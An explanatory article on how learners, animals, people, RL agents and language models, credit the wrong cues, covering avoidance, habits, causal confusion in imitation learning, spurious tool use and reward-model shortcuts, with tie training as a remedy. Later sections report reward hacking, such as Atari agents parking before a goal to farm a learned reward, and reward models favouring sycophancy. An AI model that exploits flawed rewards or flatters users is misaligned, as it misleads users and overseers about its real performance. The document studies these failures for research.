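Coarse representations involve a similar trade-off. A player who treats four slot machines as one learns about all of them from every result. This helps if the machines all have the same odds, but it keeps the player from noticing if one pays better than the others. A player who tracks each machine separately can find the better one, but has on average only a quarter as many results for judging each.

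In all these cases the learner can eventually overcome a bad bias if it gets the right evidence. The rat would need to eat the suspect food again and stay well, but its aversion makes that unlikely.

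## How avoidance and habit prevent correction

A child who fears clouds may stay in bed with the curtains drawn whenever the sky is grey, like the rat that won't try the suspect food again. The child then never gets the chance to see clouds and not be burned, so no prediction error corrects the mistake.

As before, the clouds start with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.3. Each harmless outing on a cloudy day multiplies that value by 0.7, so five outings reduce it to about 0.08. A child who goes out on one cloudy day in ten needs about fifty cloudy days to get that far, and if the child never goes out on cloudy days, the value stays at 0.5.

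In practice, how often the child goes out depends on the fear. If the chance of going out on a cloudy day is 1 minus the clouds' value, a child who starts at 0.5 completes the five outings in about seven cloudy days. A child who starts at 0.99 waits 100 cloudy days, on average, for the first outing, and this wait is nearly all of the delay. The fear drops to 0.69 after that first piece of evidence, and the second outing comes about three cloudy days later.

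The opposite mistake corrects itself. A child who wrongly believes that a hot stove is safe will touch it again and get burned.

### The hot stove effect

In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat. In their model, learners repeat choices that have gone well and drop those that have gone badly. These learners become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even though they don't dislike risk itself.

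A small example gives the reason. An activity either gains 1 or loses 1, with equal probability, so on average it is worth 0. A learner that loses on its first try gives up, and its estimate stays at −1. A learner that gains tries once more and averages the two results, which gives either 1 or 0. Across many such learners, the average estimate is

½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

Doubling the stakes doubles the bias, to −0.5, so the learners underrate riskier activities more. The bias arises because they try an activity again after early good luck, which partly averages the luck out, but stop after early bad luck and so never correct their low estimate.

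The effect can also make learners abandon something worthwhile. Suppose an activity gains 3 or loses 2 with equal probability, an average gain of 0.5, while staying at home gains 0. The learner starts with an estimate of 0, moves it halfway towards each new result, and takes part unless the estimate is negative. Half of learners quit after one attempt, and three-quarters have quit after two. Two losses in a row always make the estimate negative, so every learner eventually quits.

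Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, because the learner samples an option for longer before dropping it. But the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad.

### Precautions that take the credit for safety

A learner that meets the cue without the outcome may still not learn from it if the learner also takes a precaution that could explain why nothing happened. In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) taught people to fear a neutral signal by pairing it with electric shocks, and to press a button that prevented the shock. They then kept presenting the signal without shocks, and let only one of two groups continue to press the button.

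Finally, the experimenters presented the signal to everyone with the button unavailable. The people who had already gone without the button no longer expected much of a shock, and their skin conductance showed the usual decline in fear. Those who had been able to press it still expected a shock and still sweated, because they had learned little about the signal from the times it came without a shock.

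The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same result if the button counts as a cue with a negative value. With the signal at 1 and the button at −1, the total prediction is 0. No shock comes, so the error is 0 and the signal keeps its full value. Without the button, the error is −1, and the signal's value falls to 0.7 after one trial. Lovibond and colleagues favour a cognitive account, in which people hold beliefs about what prevents the shock, but their result fits either explanation. The participants' belief was reasonable, because the button had worked before and they could not know that the shocks had stopped. The researchers compare the button to the precautions that patients take during exposure therapy, in which they face what they fear.

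Later evidence suggests the effect depends on the precaution. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* describes earlier findings as inconsistent, and compares precautions that ruled out the threat, precautions that only reduced it, and no precautions. In both experiments, ruling out the threat prevented people from learning that the danger had passed. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that a weaker precaution interferes less with this learning. If the precaution lowers the expected shock only from 1 to 0.5, a trial without a shock still produces an error of −0.5.

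*A dimensional measure of safety behavior* let participants choose how much to protect themselves. Those who protected themselves more at the end of the extinction phase showed a larger rise at the test in how much they expected a shock, but not in skin conductance. People protected themselves less when doing so meant giving up a reward, and some extinction began.

Pressing Lovibond's button took no effort. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* compares it to carrying anxiety pills, a habit that takes so little effort that a therapist may overlook it and a patient has no reason to stop. A precaution can also maintain or strengthen a belief in danger where there was never any. In *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) suggest that people in safe situations credit their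 safety to the precaution.

### Acting too often to find out

A learner who avoids a cue never sees it appear without the outcome. Habit causes a similar problem, because someone who always takes an action can't see whether the outcome would have happened anyway. If someone takes a useless pill for every headache, and most headaches pass on their own, the pill will seem to work. Calculating the contingency requires the probability of recovery without the pill, which this person can't estimate because they have treated every headache.

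*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews twenty years of the group's experiments on this mistake. Typically, participants play a doctor and see the records of 20 to 100 fictitious patients, one at a time. Some patients take a drug, and some recover. The experimenters make recovery equally likely with and without the drug, for example 80% in both cases. Afterwards, participants rate the drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective). The right answer is 0, but people often give a higher rating, particularly when most patients recover and most take the drug.

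The Rescorla–Wagner rule also gives wrong values for a while under the same two conditions. The table below shows the drug's average value under the rule, calculated with the learning rates from a simulation by Matute and colleagues. The rates work out at 0.24 for the drug and 0.08 for the background, which is present for every patient. The true contingency is 0 in every row.

| Patients given the drug | Patients who recover | Drug and recovery together, per 100 patients | Drug's value after 50 patients | Drug's value after 100 patients |
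|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 80% | 16 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 20% | 16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Credit gradually shifts from the drug to the background, as it did from the tone to the chamber in Rescorla's experiments. This shift depends on seeing untreated patients recover, so it takes longer for a doctor who treats 80% of patients and sees few such recoveries. The rule eventually produces the right answer, but real people often stop after far fewer than 100 cases.

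#### Why people act so often

When participants can decide who gets the drug, their goal affects what they learn. Those who try to cure as many patients as possible give the drug often and tend to believe it works. Participants judge the drug much more accurately if the experimenter asks them to find out whether it works and advises them to give it about half the time.

Matute and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the drug was useless for everyone but caused side effects in one group's patients. Participants whose patients had no side effects gave the drug more often and believed more strongly that it worked. The researchers suggest that this helps explain the appeal of homeopathy. A remedy that does nothing has no side effects, so people have little reason to stop taking it and see whether they recover without it.

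An older explanation of these illusions is that believing in one's own control protects self-esteem. Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2013), in *Illusion of Control*, proposed instead that people who want an outcome act more often. To test this, they had some participants treat patients with a drug while others watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries. Both groups overrated the drug by a similar amount. In another experiment, some participants had only a small supply of the drug, and ratings depended more on how often patients received it than on whether the participant was treating or watching.

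The same reasoning may explain why depressed people sometimes judge their lack of control more accurately than others do. They may act less often, and so see more of what happens when they don't act. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, in *Making the Uncontrollable Seem Controllable*, also treat how often people act as a crucial influence on their judgements of control.

#### How much of the illusion is real?

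Some of the apparent illusion may come from the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who correctly suspects that the drug is useless, but isn't sure, can only err upwards. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* argues that such scales exaggerate the effect. They might also exaggerate the influence of giving the drug often, since a person who does so sees few untreated patients, is less certain, and therefore makes larger upward errors.

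People may also be responding to real patterns in the cases they saw. Suppose the chance of recovery is 0.8 with or without treatment, and a participant treats 32 of 40 patients. The observed contingency will typically differ from zero by about 0.16 by chance. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people's claims of control followed accidental correlations like these, and a simulated learner with no other bias showed similar illusions. The error would then be more like trusting a small sample than like vanity. But chance correlations are as often negative as positive, so they alone don't explain why the average rating rises when people act more.

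### Habits that create their own evidence

A learner can also lose knowledge it once had. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It usually goes to the printer room only for copies. One day the direct route to the coffee machine is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. Until then, being in the printer room had meant that someone wanted copies, but only because the robot preferred the direct route when fetching coffee.

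They call this policy confounding. The agent keeps some features of its situation and ignores the rest. Write s for the full situation, Φ(s) for the features the agent keeps, a for an action, and π for its policy. The policy confounds those features if, for some situation and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side is the reward for the action in situations that have those features and that the policy visits. On the right, "do" means intervening on those features, so the right side covers every situation that has them, including ones the policy never reaches. The definition also applies if the two rewards are equal but the corresponding probabilities of what happens next differ.

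#### A maze with a signal at the start

One of the test environments is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that matches the goal it should reach. It earns +1 for reaching that goal and −1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 for each step. It always knows its location but sees the signal only once, so it has to remember the color.

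While the agent is still exploring, it reaches each part of the maze after either signal, so it can't tell from its location which goal is correct and has to remember the signal. As it improves, it settles on a fixed route for each signal, going up and along the top after green, and down and along the bottom after purple. An agent on the top route has then always seen green, so it can forget the signal and choose the goal from its location alone without losing any reward.

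This habit fits the definition. If location is the only feature the agent keeps, the reward for arriving at the green goal is always +1 when the agent follows its policy, but it could be +1 or −1 if someone placed the agent there regardless of the signal. The signal is a common cause of the agent's location and the correct goal, but it affects the location only through the agent's policy.

To expose the habit, Suau's team added a patch of ice that made the agent slide from the top route to the bottom, or from the bottom to the top. An agent that had seen green and slid to the bottom then tended to head for the wrong goal. The team also tested whether agents still used the signal by swapping it in the agent's memory and measuring how much its choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced what the agent did at the top right of the maze. By 100,000 steps, that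 influence had disappeared.

#### Which agents forget

The team compared two standard training methods in this maze and in two other simple environments, with ten training runs for each. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from the agent's recent experience under its current policy. DQN (deep Q-network) also learns from a store of older experiences. With PPO, performance in the altered environments rose and then fell as the agent settled into its habits. DQN kept performing well in both the original and altered environments.

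The older experiences in DQN's store seem to have kept its performance on the ice from falling. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's performance fell too, because the store soon held little except experiences produced by its recent habits. Making the agent choose a random action 10% of the time prevented the drop. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones had a similar effect in the maze.

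Random actions weren't always enough. Another environment is a corridor where the agent must fetch a key from one end before opening a door at the other. During training it starts near the key, so it always has the key when it gets near the door. To learn that being near the door doesn't guarantee having the key, it would have to walk most of the corridor without picking up the key, and a few random steps rarely produce that.

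Suau and colleagues designed these environments to expose the problem, and they make no claim about how common it is in realistic ones. They cite earlier work in which agents chose actions based on a game's timer or background clouds, because a fixed policy always reached the same place at the same time.

### Why a baseline can weaken a habit

A follow-up found that PPO's trouble came partly from a detail of how developers usually implement it. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studied the advantage function, which many methods use to assign credit to actions:

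A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in situation s. V(Φ(s)) is the average reward expected given only the features the agent keeps, and it serves as a baseline, like the one in REINFORCE.

Let P be the share of the agent's experience, among situations with the same features, that consists of this exact situation and action. Let Q̃ be the average expected reward for the rest. Then V = P × Q + (1 − P) × Q̃, and subtracting this from Q leaves

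A = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃)

The more common an experience is, the less credit the agent gives it, so it gives almost no further credit for something it does nearly every time and a large amount for a rare exception.

Suau illustrates this with a version of the key-and-door corridor in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent earns 1 for opening the door with the key and 0 for reaching the door without it. The table gives the credit for moving right towards the door from the location next to it, when the baseline depends only on location. Without an advantage function, the credit would be Q, which is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

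| Chance of taking the best action | Arrivals with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An agent trained on Q gets a credit of 1 every time it moves right with the key, even long after it has learned to do so. Almost all of its visits to that location end this way, so it keeps strengthening a rule to go right there whether or not it has the key. With the advantage function, the credit for moving right with the key shrinks to 0.006, while a rare failure without the key still gets a credit of −0.994.

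With unlimited data, the baseline would make no difference. It helps because each update uses a small batch of experience, which may contain no visits without the key. Larger batches also helped the agents trained on Q in two of the three environments, but had little effect in the icy maze.

In all three, agents trained on Q did well in training but badly in the altered versions, while agents trained on the advantage did well in both. In the maze, the advantage-trained agents kept using the signal throughout. They also kept taking varied routes, so part of the benefit may have come from wider experience, and not only from how they weighted it.

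The original PPO agents also used the advantage function, but still failed. Suau attributes this to the way most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which undoes the advantage function's effect. For an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time, rescaling a batch of only arrivals with the key would raise the credit for moving right from 0.006 to about 0.33. When he removed the rescaling, PPO agents did well in the altered corridor. He did not test GRPO, which rescales credit in a similar way.

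Suau makes only limited claims for this. The three environments are ones his group had designed to expose the problem. The proof also assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from complete attempts, because an estimate from a network that ignores the key would also ignore it.

### Exploring in order to test a cue

Agents that learn by acting have an advantage over those that only watch, since they can intervene. But Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* that many methods, including some mathematically guaranteed to learn to perform nearly as well as possible, still relied on spurious cues when they explored too little. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it concerns reward in the training environment, where a spurious cue can work perfectly well.

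They propose an exploration strategy that lets the agent test hypotheses about causes by interacting with its environment, and report that it avoided spurious cues better than existing methods on a range of tasks. In the maze, the agent might test its hypotheses by taking the bottom route after a green signal, then trying the green goal. It would gain a point if the signal determined the correct goal and lose one if location did, so a single attempt would distinguish two explanations that thousands of ordinary attempts could not.

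Deliberate tests matter most where they rarely happen by chance. In Suau's corridor, even an agent that makes the wrong move 20% of the time arrives next to the door without the key on only about 3 visits in 1,000. An agent that set out to test the cue could do so on its next attempt.

Exploration can be dangerous, however. The simulated agent loses only a fraction of a point for a wrong turn, but a real robot might collide with something, and the rat risks being poisoned when it tests a suspect food. Developers can avoid some of the danger by having the agent explore in a simulator, or by varying the simulated environment so that the agent's usual routes no longer work.

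### When control over learning helps

Acting can also improve how a learner divides credit, even when it doesn't change what the learner sees. Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021), in *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, studied rats using ten-second cues and gaps averaging about ten seconds between trials. Trials this close together normally weaken competition between cues, so blocking often fails and a redundant cue can gain as much credit as a useful one.

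Half of the rats could start each trial by poking their noses into a hole, but they could not control which cue came or whether a reward followed. Each of the other rats was paired with one from this group and received the same cues and sugar water at the same times, regardless of its own behavior.

In the first experiment, all the rats learned that one light signalled a reward and another did not. The experimenters then added a different sound to each light and rewarded both combinations. The eight rats with control showed blocking, responding less to the sound paired with the predictive light, but their eight partners responded equally to both sounds.

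Another experiment separated how often a reward followed a sound from how much the sound changed the probability of a reward. One light was always followed by a reward when it appeared alone, but adding sound X lowered the probability to 0.75. The other light was never followed by a reward when it appeared alone, but adding sound Y raised the probability to 0.25. Rewards therefore followed X more often than Y, but under the Rescorla–Wagner rule X's value should approach 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, while Y's should approach 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. Rats with control responded more to Y. Their partners responded to the two sounds about equally, so they had failed to credit Y for making a reward more likely.

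The partners did at least as well as the rats with control in a harder task, where two cues together meant the opposite of what either meant alone, so they weren't simply inattentive or slow. Kang and colleagues suggest that animals may learn more from pleasant surprises when they have chosen to act. Their simulations show that this could produce the main results, but the rats' behaviour didn't match every prediction. Control might instead affect attention or memory. Each group had only eight rats.

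In Yarritu's experiments, by contrast, people who treated the patients were misled about as much as people who watched the same cases. The two tasks differed in what the learner controlled. The rats controlled when a trial began, and the cues competing for credit were lights and sounds. The people who treated patients controlled the possible cause itself, the treatment, and had to judge whether it had any effect.

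## Neural networks that act on or value the wrong feature

A learner that only watches someone else act can't test its cues. Many robots and self-driving systems start out this way, through imitation learning. In the simplest version, a neural network learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action at each moment from the camera images and other readings at that moment.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network trained to imitate a driver, in a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded driver very well but drives badly. An identical network with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the road, and drives well. The scenario was hypothetical, but it has since become the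 classic example of the problem.

Suppose the driver brakes ten times in 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames each time, and the light comes on one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stop and on the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is right 98% of the time. But when the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

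*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) identifies the hazard on the road as the confounder. A pedestrian who steps out causes the driver to start braking, which turns on the brake light, and to keep braking for the next second or two. The light and the braking would still be correlated in more recordings of the same driver.

De Haan and colleagues ran their own experiments on simpler tasks, including a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but included the expert's previous action in the input to some of them. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted new examples of the expert's behaviour almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations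 to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they scored lower even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

The same paper reproduces results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in a realistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but drove only about half as far. It also averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, although collision counts varied widely.

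To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, by hiding a random selection of features during training. They then either ran the network with different subsets and compared the rewards, or asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. The second method needed far fewer questions than the usual way of consulting an expert. But both methods need some access to the world or the expert beyond the recordings.

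### When hiding the cue isn't enough

Hiding the dashboard works if the light is the only such cue. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which describes a system for flying drones, reports a case with more than one. The network had learned to copy the last velocity command it had sent, and when the designers withheld that command, it relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

Driving systems have a similar problem with the car's own speed and recent movements. A car's next move usually resembles its last one, so a network can predict most of a recording by assuming the car will continue as before. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) cites research in which a simple network that used the car's own state outperformed far more complex systems. This result may reflect the tests more than the network's driving ability, since a recording contains few moments when continuing as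 before would be a mistake.

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes two remedies. One system randomly hides the car's past motion during training, and another practises in a simulated world with rewards designed to teach it about causes. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to designs that give the planning part of the network direct access to the car's motion, and proposes processing the motion and the scene separately.

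More recently, developers have added models trained on both images and text, hoping that a system that can describe a scene will also understand it. These systems have driven better in simulation. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that it's unclear whether the improvement comes from reasoning about causes or from new shortcuts in the language, because the standard driving scores don't show which.

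### A tag that makes an agent search the web

An agent that learns from its own actions can also credit the wrong cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. They used 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths questions, for which Python is useful. The agent attempted each question eight times and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm, GRPO, used these rewards to assign credit, giving every step in an attempt the same amount.

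The researchers then added a tag to all the factual questions and none of the maths questions. The tag was a label naming a web index in one training run, the word "reference" in brackets in another, and an instruction to put the final answer between special markers in a third. None of these tags affects whether a question needs a search.

After training, the researchers gave the agent new maths questions with and without the tag. Because they changed only the tag, the difference in how often the agent searched measures the tag's effect.

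| Tag on the factual questions in training | Searches on DeepMath, with and without the tag | Searches on GSM8K, with and without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% (+19.9 points) | 40.1% and 0.9% (+39.2 points) |
| "Reference" in brackets | 9.5% and 1.8% (+7.7 points) | 21.3% and 1.2% (+20.1 points) |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% and 1.7% (+21.7 points) | 9.5% and 0.0% (+9.5 points) |

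The training examples came from DeepMath, a set of maths questions. GSM8K is a set of easier word problems that the agent hadn't trained on. In agents never trained with the tags, the same text raised the search rate by less than 2 percentage points.

During training, the tag and the factual questions always appeared together, so the rules "search when the question is factual" and "search when there is a tag" led to the same rewards.

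A developer who checks only the answers could easily miss the mistake. With the web-index label, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K questions, but its accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. The agent could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. The answer-format instruction did more visible harm, lowering accuracy on the same questions from 93.4% to 81.6%.

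#### Why the code tags failed

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse. They put programming-related tags, such as the first line of a Python script, on the maths questions and tested whether these tags made the agent use Python on factual questions. They found no clear effect. The word "code" in brackets changed Python use by 0.7 points on one set of factual questions and 3.8 on another, but agents trained without tags also showed differences of up to 5.3 points.

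They think this is because the agent hadn't learned the maths task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. The tags also differed, so they ran a control with the tags swapped.

The agent still didn't start using Python on factual questions when the maths questions had search tags. Needless searches on maths rose by at most 3.5 points when code tags were on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer. So the shortcut appeared only when the agent was improving at the task and the tag was associated with the tool.

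This resembles the experiments in which rats linked taste to sickness and lights to shock, but the evidence is weaker. The rats favored a different cue for each outcome, whereas the code tags had no clear effect in either arrangement and may simply be weaker cues.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents become more vulnerable to such shortcuts as they become more capable. Their results support a narrower claim, that a shortcut can form while an agent is improving at a skill. Training improved the agent's searching, and the tag received some of the credit for that improvement. An agent that had already mastered searching might have little left to learn, and so form no shortcut. Testing whether skill or improvement creates the vulnerability would require training an agent with a tool it already uses well.

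#### How often the tag has to be right

In the main experiment, every tagged question was factual. The researchers then used only the answer-format instruction and varied the share of tagged questions paired with the search tool.

| Tagged questions that went with searching | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
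| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect disappears between 80% and 70%. It survives at 80% even though a fifth of the tagged questions gave the agent a chance to learn that the tag was unreliable. A needless search didn't lower the agent's reward if the answer was right, so those questions were weak evidence against the tag. Exactly where the drop occurs is uncertain, because each row comes from a single training run with one tag.

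#### Paying the agent not to search needlessly

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each unnecessary use of a tool:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, assessed from the question and the tool call whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Suppose all eight attempts at a maths question are right, but four include a needless search. With the ordinary reward, all eight get 1, so GRPO gives none of them any credit. With the penalty, the four without a search get 1 and the four with one get 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so GRPO gives each step a credit of +1 in the attempts without a search and −1 in the attempts with one.

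After training with the penalty, none of the three search tags raised searches by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy held up. However, searches on maths questions fell almost to zero even without a tag. The agent may have learned never to search on maths, which would hide any influence the tags still had. A more informative test would use questions that only sometimes need a search.

The study used one random seed per condition, 30 training steps and artificial tags. The 39-point effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences of 3 or 4 points might be. We also can't tell from the results how often ordinary training data contains a cue as reliable as these tags.

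### Reward models that credit the wrong feature

In the tool-use study, the reward for a right answer was sound, and the policy credited the wrong cue. With a reward model, the reward itself can be wrong. Developers usually train one on pairs of outputs, telling it which of the two a person preferred. If r is the score that the model gives an output, the usual assumption is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

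Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. Each task had a predefined true reward, which they used to generate the preferences and later to check the result. Reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons per task predicted new preferences well. The researchers then trained robots on the learned rewards and on the true ones.

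| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the reward model had credited the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. If the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, both measures are 10, and at the mouth both are 0. But if the spoon is 15 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 15 and the signed difference is −15. A robot that minimizes the signed difference will therefore move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The training examples didn't include that movement, so the two measures had always agreed.

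The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because the reward model slightly rewarded joint speed. In each task, the learned reward rated the failing robot above the one trained on the true reward. Training a policy on a reward pushes it towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be far from anything in the comparisons.

Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved the robots' behaviour, but developers may not know which features to remove. The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons was also a poor guide to how well the robot would perform. Some reward models that correctly predicted over 99% of new preferences still produced bad policies.

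#### Length, lists and flattery

Reward models for chatbots learn from people's preferences between answers. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so length can predict which answer people prefer even if they don't care about length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that reward models exploit.

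Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, also describe a bias towards numbered lists. They observe that most remedies address one bias at a time, for example by penalising length. Such a penalty can help only with a bias that developers already know about and can measure.

### Rewarding the step before the goal

A reward model can also credit the wrong moment. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour often prefer the clip that ends in a more promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. But the usual training method assumes they judge only what happens in the clips, so the reward model learns to reward the promising position itself.

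In a value function this would be correct, since a value function should give credit to steps that lead to a reward. The reward itself shouldn't, because an agent may be able to collect it for the same step again and again without going on to the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define the mistake as learning a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

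learned reward = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where β is between 0 and 1, and a larger β means more confusion between the two. (The definition also allows for shifting and rescaling the learned reward, which doesn't change the best policy.)

Even a small β can provably lead to the worst possible behaviour in a simple environment with three situations. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary situation worth 0, must pass through an unpleasant one worth −1 to reach a goal worth a large amount, and then starts again. If the goal is worth 100 and a full round takes 102 moves, 100 of them in the ordinary situation, the agent averages 99/102, or about 0.97 per move.

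Now suppose the reward model gives 5 instead of −1 for the situation just before the goal. An agent that completes each round gets an average of 105/102, or about 1.03, per move from the reward model. An agent that stays just before the goal gets 5 per move. The agent will therefore stop there, and its true reward will be −1 on every move.

Marklund and colleagues recall an older experiment in which agents learned Atari games from a reward model. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the reward model gave it credit for being close to the key. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to make the arrest.

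More data doesn't help either. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps by judging each step's future prospects, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns the value function exactly, up to a constant. Their proof of severe failure covers only the three-situation example, and they acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. The danger should be greatest where a goal is hard to reach repeatedly but the step before it is easy to repeat.

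### Tie training

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose a remedy for spurious cues in preference data that doesn't require developers to identify the cues. Developers collect pairs of equally good answers, called ties, label one answer in each pair the winner at random, and add the pairs to the ordinary training data.

The method works with a reward model, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Moya and colleagues analyse DPO in a simplified setting where the model gives each feature of an answer a weight and adds them up. Suppose there are only two features, quality and length, and only quality matters. For each pair, let q and l be the winner's quality and length minus the loser's. Their equations then give

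weight on length / weight on quality = (E[l]·E[q²] − E[q]·E[ql]) / (E[q]·E[l²] − E[l]·E[ql])

where E means the average over the training pairs. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change these averages, so it doesn't change the ratio.

For example, let E[q] = E[l] = 1, E[q²] = E[l²] = 2 and E[ql] = 1. Winners are then better and longer by the same average amount, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The ratio is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, so the model gives length as much weight as quality.

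Length doesn't always get credit. If length only tracks quality, with an average difference half as large, then E[l] = 0.5 and E[ql] = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, so length gets no weight. The theorem allows for such exceptions because its claim is that spurious weights arise "generically". But this exception requires the model to measure quality perfectly. If it measures quality only roughly, length provides more information about which answer won.

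#### Why ties reduce the weight

In a tie, q is 0, and l averages 0 because the labels are random. Ties therefore raise E[l²] relative to the other averages, which lowers the weight on length. If a quarter of the pairs in the first example are ties with typical differences in length, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.6. If those differences are twice as large, it falls to about 0.27.

The update from a single tie also shows this. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the model gives the longer one an 88% chance of winning because of its length. If the random label favors the longer answer, the prediction error is only 0.12, and the preference for length grows a little. If it favors the shorter one, the error is 0.88, and the preference shrinks by more. Since both labels are equally likely, the preference weakens on average until the model gives each answer a 50% chance.

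Developers could also train on pairs in which the better answer is shorter. That would reduce the weight on length faster, but too many such pairs would make the model score long answers too low. Developers would also need to know that length was the problem. Ties, in which both answers are equally good, can reduce the weight on a feature that nobody has thought of, as long as the answers in some ties differ in that feature.

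#### How well it works

In simple models that match the theory, tie training cut the weights on spurious features to about a third. Moya and colleagues then trained a small neural network on data in which spurious features predicted the winner, and tested it on data where the correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the training data from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70% by 32,000 pairs.

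They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as street number and lobby size, did not affect which hotel was better but correlated almost perfectly with the correct choice in training.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
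|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained on ties had more data, which might have helped by itself. But the models in the last two rows had the same amount, and training on ties with larger differences gave better results when the correlation was reversed.

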